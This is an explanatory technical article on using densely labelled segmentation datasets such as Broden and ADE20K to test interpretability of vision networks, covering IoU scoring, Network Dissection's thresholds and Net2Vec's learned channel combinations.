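# Dense per-pixel labels as a test of interpretability methods in vision networks

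## Why labelled pixels are used to test interpretability methods

A vision network is a neural network that computes something from an image, such as the name of the main object or a map of where the road is. It does this through many layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. Training determines how the network computes these numbers, and no engineer assigns them a meaning. Interpretability research tries to find out what they represent. It often produces short labels, such as "wheel detector" or "grass detector", for individual units. A unit is one channel or neuron in a layer.

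In many studies, a researcher labels a unit by looking at the images or image patches that activate it most and writing down what they seem to have in common. Nothing inside the network confirms this label. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, found features for recognisable aircraft structures this way, but also reported that some features mixed several things and that their position in the image was only roughly right.

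In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) give an example of how wrong a feature's label can be. They searched DINOv2, a network that Meta trained on images without captions, for a feature that responds to Brazil, and found one that was active on their Brazilian pictures. But the photographs that activated it most in ImageNet, a large collection of images sorted by object class, showed lamps. Without checking ImageNet, they could have reported the feature as a Brazil detector.

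Researchers can check claims about what a unit detects by using dense labels, which assign a concept to every pixel of an image, or nearly every pixel. The pixels in an image that share a label form that concept's mask. If a unit detects wheels, it should be active inside the wheel masks and inactive elsewhere, and researchers can test this by counting pixels.

### Activation maps, patch tokens and sparse features

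Most dense labels were made for semantic segmentation, the task of predicting a class label for each pixel. Given a street photograph, a segmentation network returns a map of the same size in which each pixel is labelled "road", "sky", "person" and so on. Computer vision researchers paid for large sets of hand-labelled images to train and score such networks, and interpretability researchers later reused the labelled images.

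To compare a unit with a mask, researchers need to know where in the image the unit is active. In a convolutional network, this is directly available, because each channel applies the same small filter at every position and so produces a grid of values, the activation map. The grid is coarse, with only 13 by 13 positions for the whole image in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Researchers therefore stretch the map to the size of the mask, usually by bilinear interpolation, which sets each new pixel to a weighted average of the four nearest grid values. They then choose a threshold and count pixels with values above it as active.

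A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares and holds one vector, the patch token, for each square. In the version of DINOv2 called ViT-B/14, the squares are 14 pixels wide, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patch tokens, each a vector of 768 numbers. Reading one of these numbers at all 256 positions again gives an activation map. However, each layer lets the patch tokens exchange information, so a token can reflect more than the content of its own square. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) distinguishes patch-token features that encode local content from those that capture the wider context of the image. A feature of the second kind may be active away from the evidence for it.

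Researchers can also use the labels to train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier fitted to frozen activations to predict a label. For segmentation, the probe computes one score per class for each patch token, and the resulting coarse map is interpolated to full size. Stevens and colleagues trained such a probe on DINOv2 and reached an mIoU (the usual score for segmentation networks, explained below) of 35.1 per cent on a standard set of scene photographs. A good probe shows that the activations contain enough information to tell the classes apart with a weighted sum. However, the probe learns its own weights, and the network may never combine its activations in that way.

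A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels at all. The motivation for it is that a single unit often takes part in several unrelated concepts, so that no one label fits. An SAE rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Stevens and colleagues use, an activation vector x first passes through an encoder and then through a decoder:

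f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here the matrices W and offsets b are learned, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f). The first term is the reconstruction error. The penalty S(f) grows with the size of the entries of f and drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Stevens and colleagues expanded each vector to 24,576 entries, 32 times its original length. Each entry belongs to one dictionary direction, and a sparse feature is that direction together with its activation map. The map comes from running the SAE on every patch token separately. *CFM* (2026) does this for CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on images with their captions, to show a concept's strength across the image as a heat map.

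### Measuring the overlap

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels two regions share divided by the number in at least one of them. If the mask for "wheel" covers 100 pixels, a unit is active on 80, and 60 belong to both, the union has 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels and the IoU is 60/120 = 0.5.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of active pixels that lie in the mask, 60/80 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the mask that is active, 60/100 = 0.6. F1 is therefore 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6), or about 0.67. For two regions, F1 always equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so the two scores rank the same regions in the same order, and F1 is higher unless both are 0 or 1. A reader comparing an F1 from one study with an IoU from another has to convert one of them first.

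Neither score shows what kind of mistake the unit makes. Suppose a lower threshold in the example makes the unit active on 160 pixels, 90 of them in the mask. The IoU barely changes (90/170, about 0.53). But the unit previously missed two fifths of the wheel and covered only a little outside it, and it now covers nearly the whole wheel and 70 pixels outside it.

Researchers usually calculate IoU by dividing the total number of shared pixels across all images by the total number of union pixels. Images without the concept therefore count too, because activity in them enlarges the union. For segmentation networks, the mIoU is the average IoU over classes. The score also depends on the size of the concept. A unit that is active everywhere gets an IoU of 0.3 for a concept that fills 30 per cent of all pixels, and 0.01 for one that fills 1 per cent. The coarse grid also lowers scores for small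 objects. If an object of 10 by 10 pixels sits inside one 14 by 14 patch, and the whole patch counts as active, the IoU is 100/196, or 0.51, even though the unit is active in exactly the right patch.

### The case for dense labels

Many evaluations of SAEs use no outside reference. They measure how well the SAE reconstructs the activations, how few entries it uses, or how distinct its dictionary directions are from one another. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared several such measures on SAEs for vision networks. It added a score for which language models guess a feature's meaning from captions of image patches, then use that guess to predict how active the feature is on other patches. The established measures correlated neither with one another nor with this new score. A good value on one measure is therefore weak evidence for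 a good value on another, though the result doesn't show which measure to trust.

Reconstruction error can also be misleading. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that, for a fixed number of active features, the dictionary with the lowest error can be one whose directions each mix several concepts. Their own SAE, which encourages neighbouring patches to share features, reconstructs DINOv2 activations less well than a standard SAE, but its best feature for each class matches the labels better. With one common way of enforcing sparsity, its best features reached 65.4 per cent of the F1 of a linear probe, against 57.5 per cent for the standard SAE. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, conclude more generally that whether features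 match human concepts needs to be tested explicitly against human annotations.

Klotz and colleagues run that test with labels for whole images. Annotators make both whole-image and pixel labels without seeing the network, so nobody can adjust the labels to suit the unit. But pixel labels show whether the concept is present at each position, not just whether it appears somewhere in the image. With 256 patch tokens per image, 2,000 images provide 512,000 comparisons, covering patches with and without the concept. The effective number is smaller because neighbouring patches resemble each other. Mencattini and colleagues found that a patch's neighbours predict its activation better than the same number of patches drawn at random from the same image.

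The most important advantage of dense labels is that they can separate things that tend to appear together. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs contain boats, and water appears in 95 of those and in 20 of the others. With image-level labels, a unit that detects water and ignores boats would have a precision of 95/115 and a recall of 95/100 as a boat detector, for an F1 of 0.88. Against boat masks, the same unit would score close to zero, because water and boats occupy different pixels. Dense labels cannot separate properties that occupy the same pixels. A unit for dark round shapes and a unit for wheels are active in much the same places on a street photograph, so telling them apart requires other images or other labels.

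Labels for parts and materials suit what intermediate layers may contain. Halfway through, a network that recognises cars may have units for wheels, windows or shiny metal rather than a unit for cars. Losch, Fritz and Schiele, in *Semantic Bottleneck Layers*, used a collection with nine labelled parts for cars and fourteen for people, plus materials such as glass and rubber. One pixel can have several labels. In Broden, the collection that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled in *Network Dissection* to score single units, a pixel on the leg of a black cat is labelled as cat, leg and black.

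The method is also limited to the concepts labelled in the dataset. As Bau and colleagues note, a unit that matches an understandable concept scores badly if the dataset has no label for it. Dense labels could test whether the DINOv2 feature above detects lamps, but not whether it detects Brazil, because Brazil has no outline in a photograph.

Five datasets recur in this field, and they differ in what they leave out.

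| Dataset | Images | What carries a label |
|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | Indoor and outdoor scenes | Nearly every pixel, with objects and surfaces such as lamp, wall and sky; many objects also have labelled parts |
| COCO-Stuff | Everyday photographs | 80 classes of countable objects, plus "stuff" without a fixed shape, such as grass and sky |
| Cityscapes | Street scenes taken from a car | Road, buildings, people, vehicles and the like, 19 classes in the usual evaluation |
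| Pascal VOC | Photographs of common objects | 20 object classes; everything else is "background" |
| PartImageNet | ImageNet photographs, mostly of animals and vehicles | Parts of the main object, such as the head, body, feet and tail of a four-legged animal |

Pascal VOC has no label for grass, so all of a grass detector's activity counts as error. The same detector might score well on ADE20K or COCO-Stuff, which label grass.

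### Measuring any network, and explaining a segmentation network

Segmentation data have two roles in interpretability research that are easily confused. In one, researchers use the labels to measure what a network has learned, and the network can be of any kind. Bau and colleagues applied their labels to classifiers that had learned to name a scene, such as a kitchen or a coast, from one word per photograph. These classifiers had never been shown the outline of a lamp, so when one of their units matches lamp masks, researchers learn something about what training on scene names produces.

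In the other role, the segmentation network is itself the thing to explain. Researchers want to know why the network labels a certain pixel "road" and which internal units lead to that output. The network was trained on the class labels, so agreement between its output and those labels measures how well training went, and a unit near the output that matches "road" is not very surprising. Losch and colleagues explain a network for Cityscapes, and the part and material labels are informative in their case because the 19 output classes do not include wheels or glass. They also score the network's channels against labels, so both roles occur in one study. Segmentation networks are also practical to study because they give an output for every pixel. If a researcher removes a feature, the change in the output has a location, and the researcher can check whether it falls on the right region.

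### Alignment and faithfulness

Alignment is agreement between where a unit or feature is active and where a concept is labelled. Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and what the network uses to produce its output. IoU and F1 against a mask measure alignment. Bau and colleagues, and later Klotz and colleagues, define interpretability as alignment with human concepts. This is a legitimate definition, but a network can count as highly interpretable under it even if we don't know what drives the network's output.

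Alignment and faithfulness can each occur without the other. A unit can match the sky masks perfectly even if every later layer gives it a weight of zero, in which case the network makes no use of it. An attribution map is a heatmap that estimates how much each image position contributed to an output. If a classifier outputs "boat" because of the water, a correct attribution map would highlight the water and score zero against the boat mask, while a map that highlighted the boat would score well but be wrong about the network.

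The literature does not always distinguish between how well an explanation matches labelled regions and how faithfully it reflects the model. The review *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists two separate procedures: comparing an explanation with labelled regions, and removing pixels to see whether the model's decision changes. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) define fidelity as how faithfully an explanation reflects the model's behaviour, but they count overlap with ground-truth masks as a measure of fidelity, alongside tests that remove pixels. That would be right only if the network relied on the object's own pixels, which is what the explanation was meant to show. *Deep Integrated Explanations* (2023) reports how well its heatmaps match object masks for comparison with earlier work, but notes that a better match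 does not necessarily mean a better explanation.

A feature that aligns with a label may encode the labelled concept or only something that accompanies it. Klotz and colleagues test this with pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one, and check that the matched features change in the expected direction. A feature can pass this test and still have no influence on any of the network's outputs.

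Researchers test whether a unit or feature influences the output by ablation, which means removing it from the computation and seeing what changes. Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "sand" feature at every patch of a beach photograph and passed the altered activations through the last layer of DINOv2 and their linear probe. The probe then labelled the former sand patches "earth, ground" and "water", and its labels for the other patches hardly changed. This is evidence that the feature is used, though only on images the researchers selected. They also trained the probe themselves on ADE20K, so the result partly reflects how the probe uses the feature, not just how DINOv2 does.

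## Network Dissection and the scoring of single units

Network Dissection, published in 2017 by Bau and colleagues at MIT, scores every channel, or unit, of a convolutional network against a large vocabulary of visual concepts. It treats each unit as a crude segmentation network for a single class and measures the quality of its segmentation with IoU. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) added more networks, a more detailed human check and a discussion of the method's biases.

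### The Broden dataset

The score needs images labelled for many kinds of concept. No existing dataset covered them all, so Bau and colleagues merged five into Broden (the "broadly and densely labelled dataset"). ADE supplies scenes, objects and parts, and OpenSurfaces supplies materials. Pascal-Context adds more objects, Pascal-Part adds more parts, and the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD) adds textures.

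| Kind of concept | Labels | Average number of images per label |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

Each label is an English word. The researchers merged synonyms across the sources, dropped distinctions such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least ten images. Scene and texture labels are not strictly dense because they apply to whole images, so the mask for "kitchen" is every pixel of every kitchen photograph. The colour labels apply to single pixels, but software assigned them using a model of how people name colours.

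Both papers give a total of 1,197 concepts, but the rows of the table add up to 1,376, and neither paper explains the difference. Words that belong to two kinds may explain some of it, since "mountain" appears in the results as both an object and a scene. The papers also don't give the number of images in Broden, but it must be at least 59,250, because the average colour occurs in that many.

### From activations to a label

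The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The researchers run every Broden image x through the network and record the activation map A_k(x) of each unit k. They then pool the unit's values from all positions in all images and find the threshold T_k that only 0.5 per cent of them exceed:

P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005

Each unit gets its own threshold, because units differ in the range of their values. The thresholds are strict. In conv5, the last of AlexNet's five convolutional layers, each unit's map has 169 positions, so a unit is active at 0.85 positions per image on average. If it covers a tenth of the image whenever it is active, it is active in only one image out of twenty.

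Next, the researchers stretch the map to the size of the concept masks by bilinear interpolation. They place each value at the centre of the unit's receptive field, the region of the image that can influence that value. The pixels where the stretched map reaches T_k form a binary mask M_k(x). If L_c(x) is the mask of concept c, the score is

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

where |·| counts pixels and both sums run over images.

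Bau and colleagues score each concept only on images that have at least one label of the same kind. The sums for an object, for example, include only images with object labels. Otherwise, a dog detector would lose points for being active on a dog in a texture photograph from DTD, which has no object labels.

Each unit gets a score for every concept. The concept with the highest score becomes the unit's label, and the unit counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04. Bau and colleagues summarize a layer by the number of different concepts its detectors cover, which they call the number of unique detectors.

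The group counts concepts rather than units because many units can share a label, as its published unit lists show. MIT CSAIL's *166/384 units covering 20 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* is the list for AlexNet's fourth layer, conv4, after only about 1,100 training steps. At least 19 of the 166 units are labeled "grass". For conv5 of the trained network, MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists fewer detectors but about three times as many concepts. It still has duplicates, with six units labeled "tree" and five labeled "grass".

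### Checking the labels with human raters

To test whether the labels make sense to people, the researchers used an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs sorted into 205 kinds of scene. Raters in an earlier study had written short phrases describing each unit. Other raters then judged whether each phrase was valid, and units with a valid phrase counted as interpretable.

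For these units, Zhou and colleagues showed raters 15 images with the most active regions highlighted, along with either the human phrase or the Network Dissection label. The raters, who did not know where the words came from, answered yes or no to whether they described most of the regions.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrase accepted | Network Dissection label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
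| conv1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% | 71% |

The labels are best in conv5 and poor in conv1. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor labels in conv1 to Broden's vocabulary, whose colours and textures describe only a minority of the units there well. Textures are still a problem in conv5, where Zhou and colleagues report that raters accepted 75 per cent of the labels for object units but only 39 per cent for texture units. The raters accepted 96 per cent of the human phrases for texture units.

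The acceptance rates cover only units that people could describe. About 138 of the 256 units in conv5 (54 per cent) are interpretable and have a label that raters accept.

The raters also judged only the regions where a unit is most active. They could confirm that a unit's strongest activity falls on lamps, but not that it is active on most lamps. IoU is lower when a unit misses lamps, so the human check and the score partly measure different things. People could describe 194 units in conv5, but the unit list has only 99 above the cut-off, so at least 95 of the units people could describe don't count as detectors.

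When people's description of a unit differs from the method's label, the human description is often more visual. In Bau and colleagues' examples, people described one unit as "horizontal lines" and another as "orange", while the method labeled them "crosswalk" and "food". Crosswalks consist of horizontal lines in many photographs, and Broden has no label for horizontal lines in general.

### Rotating the representation

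Even if single units match concepts, combinations of units might match them just as well. The activations at one position of conv5 form a vector of 256 numbers, and each unit is one axis of the space of these vectors. Szegedy and colleagues claimed in 2013 that random combinations of units are as interpretable as the units themselves. If so, almost any direction in the space would match some concept, and there would be little reason to study units in particular.

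Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the space. With two units, one that has the value w on wheels and one that has the value g on grass, a rotation by 45 degrees gives two new values:

r₁ = (w + g)/√2

r₂ = (w − g)/√2

The first new unit is active on both wheels and grass, so its label is less clear. But the rotation loses no information, because (r₁ + r₂)/√2 recovers w. In conv5 the rotation is a random 256 by 256 orthogonal matrix Q, and each new unit mixes all 256 old ones. If f(x) is the original layer and g now stands for the rest of the network, then the altered network g′(r) = g(Qᵀr) applied to the rotated layer Qf(x) gives exactly the original output, because QᵀQ is the identity.

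The rotated layer had 80 per cent fewer unique detectors than the original. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which grew with the amount of rotation. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

They also checked whether a network can learn from a rotated layer without being given the reverse rotation. They froze the lower layers of a scene classifier with an accuracy of 50.3 per cent and retrained the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9 per cent with the original layer and to 51.7 per cent with the rotated one. The rotation therefore barely affected how useful the layer was for the task, even though it greatly changed how well the layer's units matched the labels.

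This is good evidence against the claim that all directions are alike. Training lines up some concepts with single units, at least in AlexNet. But the experiment compares units only with random directions, and a direction chosen for a concept could match it better than any unit does. The experiment also doesn't show that the upper layers rely on the aligned units, since those layers work equally well without them.

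The rotated layer also helps show how easy the cut-off is to pass. MIT CSAIL's *49/384 units covering 17 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists the detectors in a fully rotated conv4. Many have the texture label "grid", with scores up to 0.17. Random directions can evidently respond to repetitive textures well enough to score higher than many object detectors in an ordinary network.

One result supports using dense labels rather than top images. For some concepts, such as heads, Zhou and colleagues found a direction in the rotated layer whose most activating images looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single unit's. Someone looking only at the top images would have missed this difference.

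Batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales the activations of each layer, may have an effect similar to rotation. Bau and colleagues trained one AlexNet with it and found far fewer detectors, although accuracy was slightly higher (50.5 per cent, against 50.0 without it). They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes, but did not test this separately.

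Zhou and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing how units are used when they trained a linear classifier to recognise human actions from a network's last convolutional layer. The classifier's score for a class is a sum Σ w_n x_n, where x_n is the total activation of unit n and w_n is a learned weight, so unit n contributes exactly w_n x_n. For a photograph that the classifier correctly labelled "fishing", the units with the largest contributions included detectors for person, tree, river and water. These contributions faithfully explain the new classifier's score, but not the network's own output. Describing them with words like "river" is also only as reliable as the unit labels.

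### Comparing networks

With one number per layer, the researchers could compare networks of different designs. The findings date from 2017 and cover convolutional networks from 2012 to 2016.

In AlexNet, colour and texture detectors dominate the first two layers, and objects and parts become more common towards conv5. Zhou and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of several networks and found the most unique detectors in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They suggest that depth is the reason. But ResNet-152 also has 2,048 units in that layer, against 256 in AlexNet, which gives it more chances to match a concept. VGG had the most unique detectors relative to its number of units. Zhou and colleagues concede that their count may favour large networks.

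Widening AlexNet provides a rough check on this. When Bau and colleagues tripled its conv5 layer to 768 units, they found many more concepts at nearly the same accuracy, but going further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few. Width clearly matters, but because the gains leveled off, it probably doesn't explain ResNet's lead by itself.

Networks trained to recognise scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's object classes. Both papers explain this by saying that a scene consists of many objects, so it helps to detect them. Part of the gap could also come from Broden, because its scene labels and many of its object labels come from ADE's scene photographs. ImageNet's classes include many dog breeds, but units that tell breeds apart would all be scored against the single label "dog".

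The researchers also examined self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as reordering the shuffled pieces of an image. These networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors. MIT CSAIL's *48/256 units covering 21 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists the detectors in a network trained to predict the sound that goes with a video frame, and MIT CSAIL's *37/256 units covering 13 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists those in a network trained to predict the camera's motion. The scene classifier of the same design covers 61 concepts. A network that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour.

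Bau and colleagues concluded that no self-supervised task came close to training with ImageNet or Places labels. That held for the tasks of the time, nearly all tested on AlexNet. The result shouldn't be assumed to apply to DINOv2, which also learned without labels but is a different type of network trained with a much later method.

The number of object detectors in a network is only loosely related to its accuracy. When Bau and colleagues reused each network's last layer to recognise human actions, networks with more object detectors tended to be more accurate. But the best layer for this task came from the ResNet trained on ImageNet, which had fewer object detectors than the ResNet trained on scenes.

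How units change during further training gives some insight into what their labels mean. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued training it on scenes. Of the 256 units in conv5, 139 kept their concept. For the 117 that changed, the old and new concepts mostly looked alike: 47 pairs had a similar shape, 31 a similar texture and 18 similar colours. One unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls. This suggests that the unit had already been responding in part to something white and irregular, which "dog" described well enough on the images used. The early grass detectors in conv4 may likewise be responding to green, fine-grained areas. The best of them scores 0.14 after about 1,100 training steps, slightly more than the best grass unit in the trained conv5 (0.13), so that amount of training may be enough to pick out such areas.

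### What the two constants allow

Network Dissection counts a unit as active at 0.5 per cent of positions and uses a cut-off score of 0.04. Together, these two fixed numbers limit which concepts a unit can be said to detect, however good the unit is.

Suppose a unit is active on exactly 0.5 per cent of the scored pixels, and let p be the share of those pixels that the concept covers. The best possible overlap occurs when the smaller region lies entirely inside the larger one. The intersection is then the smaller region and the union is the larger one, so

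highest possible IoU = min(0.005, p) / max(0.005, p)

For a small concept this is p/0.005, which reaches 0.04 only if p is at least 0.0002, or 0.02 per cent. For a large concept it is 0.005/p, which reaches 0.04 only if p is at most 0.125, or 12.5 per cent. Outside this range no unit can pass. Within it, the cut-off is much stricter for some concepts than for others:

| Concept's share of scored pixels | Highest possible IoU | Share of the unit's active pixels that must lie on the concept to reach 0.04 | Share of the concept the unit must then cover |
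|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.04 | 4% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 5% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% | 8% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 12% | 6% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% | 4% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% | 4% |

In the third row, perhaps the most surprising, the concept covers 0.5 per cent of the pixels, and a unit can get the label even if 92 per cent of its active pixels lie elsewhere. That is still far above chance, since a unit active at random would have only 0.5 per cent of its active pixels on the concept. But calling such a unit a "lamp detector" overstates how selective it is. For a concept that covers 10 per cent of the pixels, a unit must have four-fifths of its active pixels on the concept to get the label.

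This also makes scores for different concepts hard to compare. In the trained AlexNet, the best car unit scores 0.19 and the best tree unit 0.06. If trees cover 5 per cent of the scored pixels, no tree unit could score above 0.10, so 0.06 would be a fairly good result. The best examples Bau and colleagues show come from ResNet, with 0.29 for trains and 0.22 for dogs.

All of this assumes that the unit is active on 0.5 per cent of the pixels scored for the concept. The threshold sets that share only across all activation-map positions in Broden. Interpolation changes the share a little, and CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, the group's later and faster code, gives slightly different results because it upsamples the maps differently. Scoring each concept only on images with labels of its kind can change the share much more. If the unit is active on a share *a* of the scored pixels, the allowed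 range is 0.04*a* to 25*a*.

For colours the assumption is nearly exact, because every image has colour labels and so counts towards the score. Each pixel has one of eleven colours, so the average colour covers 9 per cent of pixels, and common ones could easily cover more than 12.5 per cent. In MIT CSAIL's *13/96 units covering 7 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, the list for the first layer of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet, the best red unit passes with a score of 0.11 and a white unit fails with 0.03. If white covers a sixth of all pixels, 0.03 is the highest score any white unit could get. The red unit's score implies that red covers at most about 4.5 per cent. The white unit may be as selective as the red one and fail only because white is common.

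The assumption can be far off for textures, which have 47 labels with an average of 140 images each, so at most 6,580 images are scored. A unit's active pixels in all of Broden add up to about 296 full images (0.5 per cent of 59,250). If all of them fell on texture images, the unit would be active on 4.5 per cent of the scored pixels. The upper limit would then disappear, and the lower one would rise to 0.18 per cent. A unit that is rarely active on texture images would have an upper limit far below 12.5 per cent.

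For objects and parts, the lower limit is more likely to matter. If 20,000 images have object labels, 0.02 per cent of the scored pixels is equivalent to four full images. An object that appears in 491 of the images, the average for Broden, would have to fill 0.8 per cent of each, and an object with the minimum of ten images would have to fill 40 per cent of each. A unit with average activity on these images therefore has practically no chance of matching some of the small and rare objects in the vocabulary.

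### The authors' replies on thresholds and missing concepts

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that another cut-off would give different numbers of detectors, but say the order of the networks stays the same. This is a reasonable defence of the comparisons between networks, which were the main purpose. It doesn't help with a single unit that scores 0.045 for "lamp", because whether the unit counts as a lamp detector depends on a cut-off chosen by convention.

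Zhou and colleagues tried activation thresholds between 0.25 and 4 per cent. They identified fewer objects at thresholds stricter than 0.5 per cent, and matched more units with colours, textures and large regions at looser ones. They describe one unit that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses, both of which are best labelled "brown" at loose thresholds. They argue that the strict threshold is right because it brings out what is specific about each unit.

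The arithmetic above accounts for some of this shift. When a unit is active on 4 per cent of the pixels, the highest possible score for a concept that covers 0.5 per cent falls from 1 to 0.125, while the highest possible score for a colour that covers 10 per cent rises from 0.05 to 0.4. Large concepts would gain even for an ordinary unit. But the horse unit does respond moderately to other brown things, and later layers receive those moderate values along with the highest ones. "Horse" describes the unit's strongest activity and "brown" describes a wider range of it, but neither description is complete. Losch and colleagues later proposed a score that needs no threshold.

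Concepts missing from the vocabulary are harder to deal with. Zhou and colleagues give the example that a unit might detect the corner of a room, which Broden has no label for. A unit could also be more specific than any label. If it detects only the legs of wooden stools, it covers too little of the area labeled "chair" to score well for that concept. Both papers propose enlarging the vocabulary in future versions. That would help with stool legs, but less with things that people find difficult to name or outline.

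A low score can therefore mean that the unit mixes several things, that its concept has no label, that the concept is too large or small for the constants, or that the concept is spread over several units. Zhou and colleagues list this last problem among the biases of their method, since scoring units one at a time cannot find a group that represents a concept jointly.

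## Combining units with learned weights and logical formulas

Labelling units one at a time works poorly if a concept is spread over several units, or if one unit responds to several concepts. Net2Vec addresses the first problem by learning a weighted sum of units that matches a concept's mask. Compositional explanations address the second by describing a unit with a logical formula of concepts, such as "water AND NOT blue", whose combined mask matches the unit's activations.

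### Net2Vec

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, begin with a counting argument. A layer usually has far fewer channels than the number of concepts a network may need for a complex scene, so the network must represent at least some concepts with combinations of channels. To find such a combination for a concept, they keep the network frozen and learn one weight w_k for each channel k of a layer. The predicted mask is

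M(x; w) = σ(Σ_k w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k])

A_k(x) and T_k are the channel's activation map and threshold, as in Network Dissection. The term 1[…] is 1 where the channel is above its threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps the weighted sum to a number between 0 and 1, and a pixel counts as part of the concept if this number is above 0.5, which happens when the sum is positive. Negative weights let one channel cancel another. If a channel for wheels has the weight 2 and a channel for round windows has the weight −3, a position where both are active has a weighted sum of −1 and is left out of the wheel mask. Setting one weight to 1 and all others to 0 gives a single-channel detector.

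Training minimises a weighted cross-entropy, which for one pixel is

loss = −[α · y · log M + (1 − α) · (1 − y) · log(1 − M)]

(The formula in the paper omits the logarithms, although the text calls the loss a cross-entropy.) Here y is 1 on the concept and 0 elsewhere, and α is 1 minus the average share of the image that the concept covers. If dogs fill 20 per cent of an image on average, each dog pixel has a weight of 0.8 and each other pixel 0.2. The dog pixels and the other pixels have the same total weight, so predicting "no dog" everywhere can't give a low loss.

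Fong and Vedaldi mainly studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using the 682 Broden concepts with pixel labels. For each concept, they chose the best single channel on training images, then compared it with the learned combination on separate validation images. The combination did at least as well for 91.6 per cent of concepts in conv1 and 75.7 per cent in conv5. For some colours, its IoU was up to four times that of the single channel.

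The best single channel still outperformed the learned combination for about a quarter of the concepts in conv5. The combination could have copied that channel, so the channel's better score can't mean that it holds more information than all the channels together. Fong and Vedaldi found that most of these concepts either had only 10 to 100 training images, which led to overfitting, or were objects that filled less than 1 per cent of the image.

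### How many channels a concept needs

Fong and Vedaldi ranked the conv5 channels by the size of their weights, kept the top-ranked ones and trained new weights for those, to find out how many channels are enough. Segmentation was best with 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For the simpler task of deciding whether a concept occurs anywhere in the image, scenes needed about 15 channels, and performance on most other kinds of concept stopped improving by 50.

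These numbers depend on the training as well as on the network. For parts and materials, scores fell when more than 8 channels were available, even though a sum over 128 channels can reproduce any sum over 8 by setting the other 120 weights to zero. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that learning becomes less stable with more weights. With more labelled images or a better training method, the best number might be higher. Still, 16 has become a convention. For example, *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses a 16-channel version of Net2Vec as a baseline because Fong and Vedaldi found 16 best for objects.

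Concepts also share channels. One conv5 channel segments sheep, horses and cows, and seems to respond to the torso of a grazing animal. Network Dissection would give it only one of these labels.

Bau and colleagues had found few object detectors in self-supervised networks, but these results suggest that some of the concepts that seemed to be missing may have been spread over many channels. Combining channels improved the scores of self-supervised networks five- to sixfold, compared with two- to fourfold for networks trained with labels.

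### Whether the network uses the combination

A learned combination may be a detector that the researchers built and the network doesn't have. Suppose a layer has two units, a and b, and the next layer computes only a − b. A learned combination can compute a + b, which distinguishes a position where both units are active (a + b = 2) from one where neither is (a + b = 0). The next layer can't distinguish them, because a − b = 0 in both cases. If this distinction happens to match a concept, the combination will also segment the concept well on validation images. Testing on those images guards against overfitting, but it can't show that later layers use what the combination computes.

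Fong and Vedaldi found that, for 82 per cent of concepts in conv5, a channel's weight was significantly correlated with how well that channel segments the concept alone. The combinations therefore seem mostly to pool channels that already match the concept somewhat, which makes a purely artificial detector less likely. This is still only evidence of alignment, because Fong and Vedaldi did not test the effect of removing the combinations from the network.

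Fong and Vedaldi train and score each combination only on images that contain the concept, so a dog detector is never penalized for responding to a cat in a photograph without dogs. It may have learned only to separate animals from their surroundings. This could partly explain why the weights for "dog" are so close to those for "cat" (cosine similarity 0.81) and "horse" (0.73), which Fong and Vedaldi interpret as a meaningful relationship between the concepts in the network.

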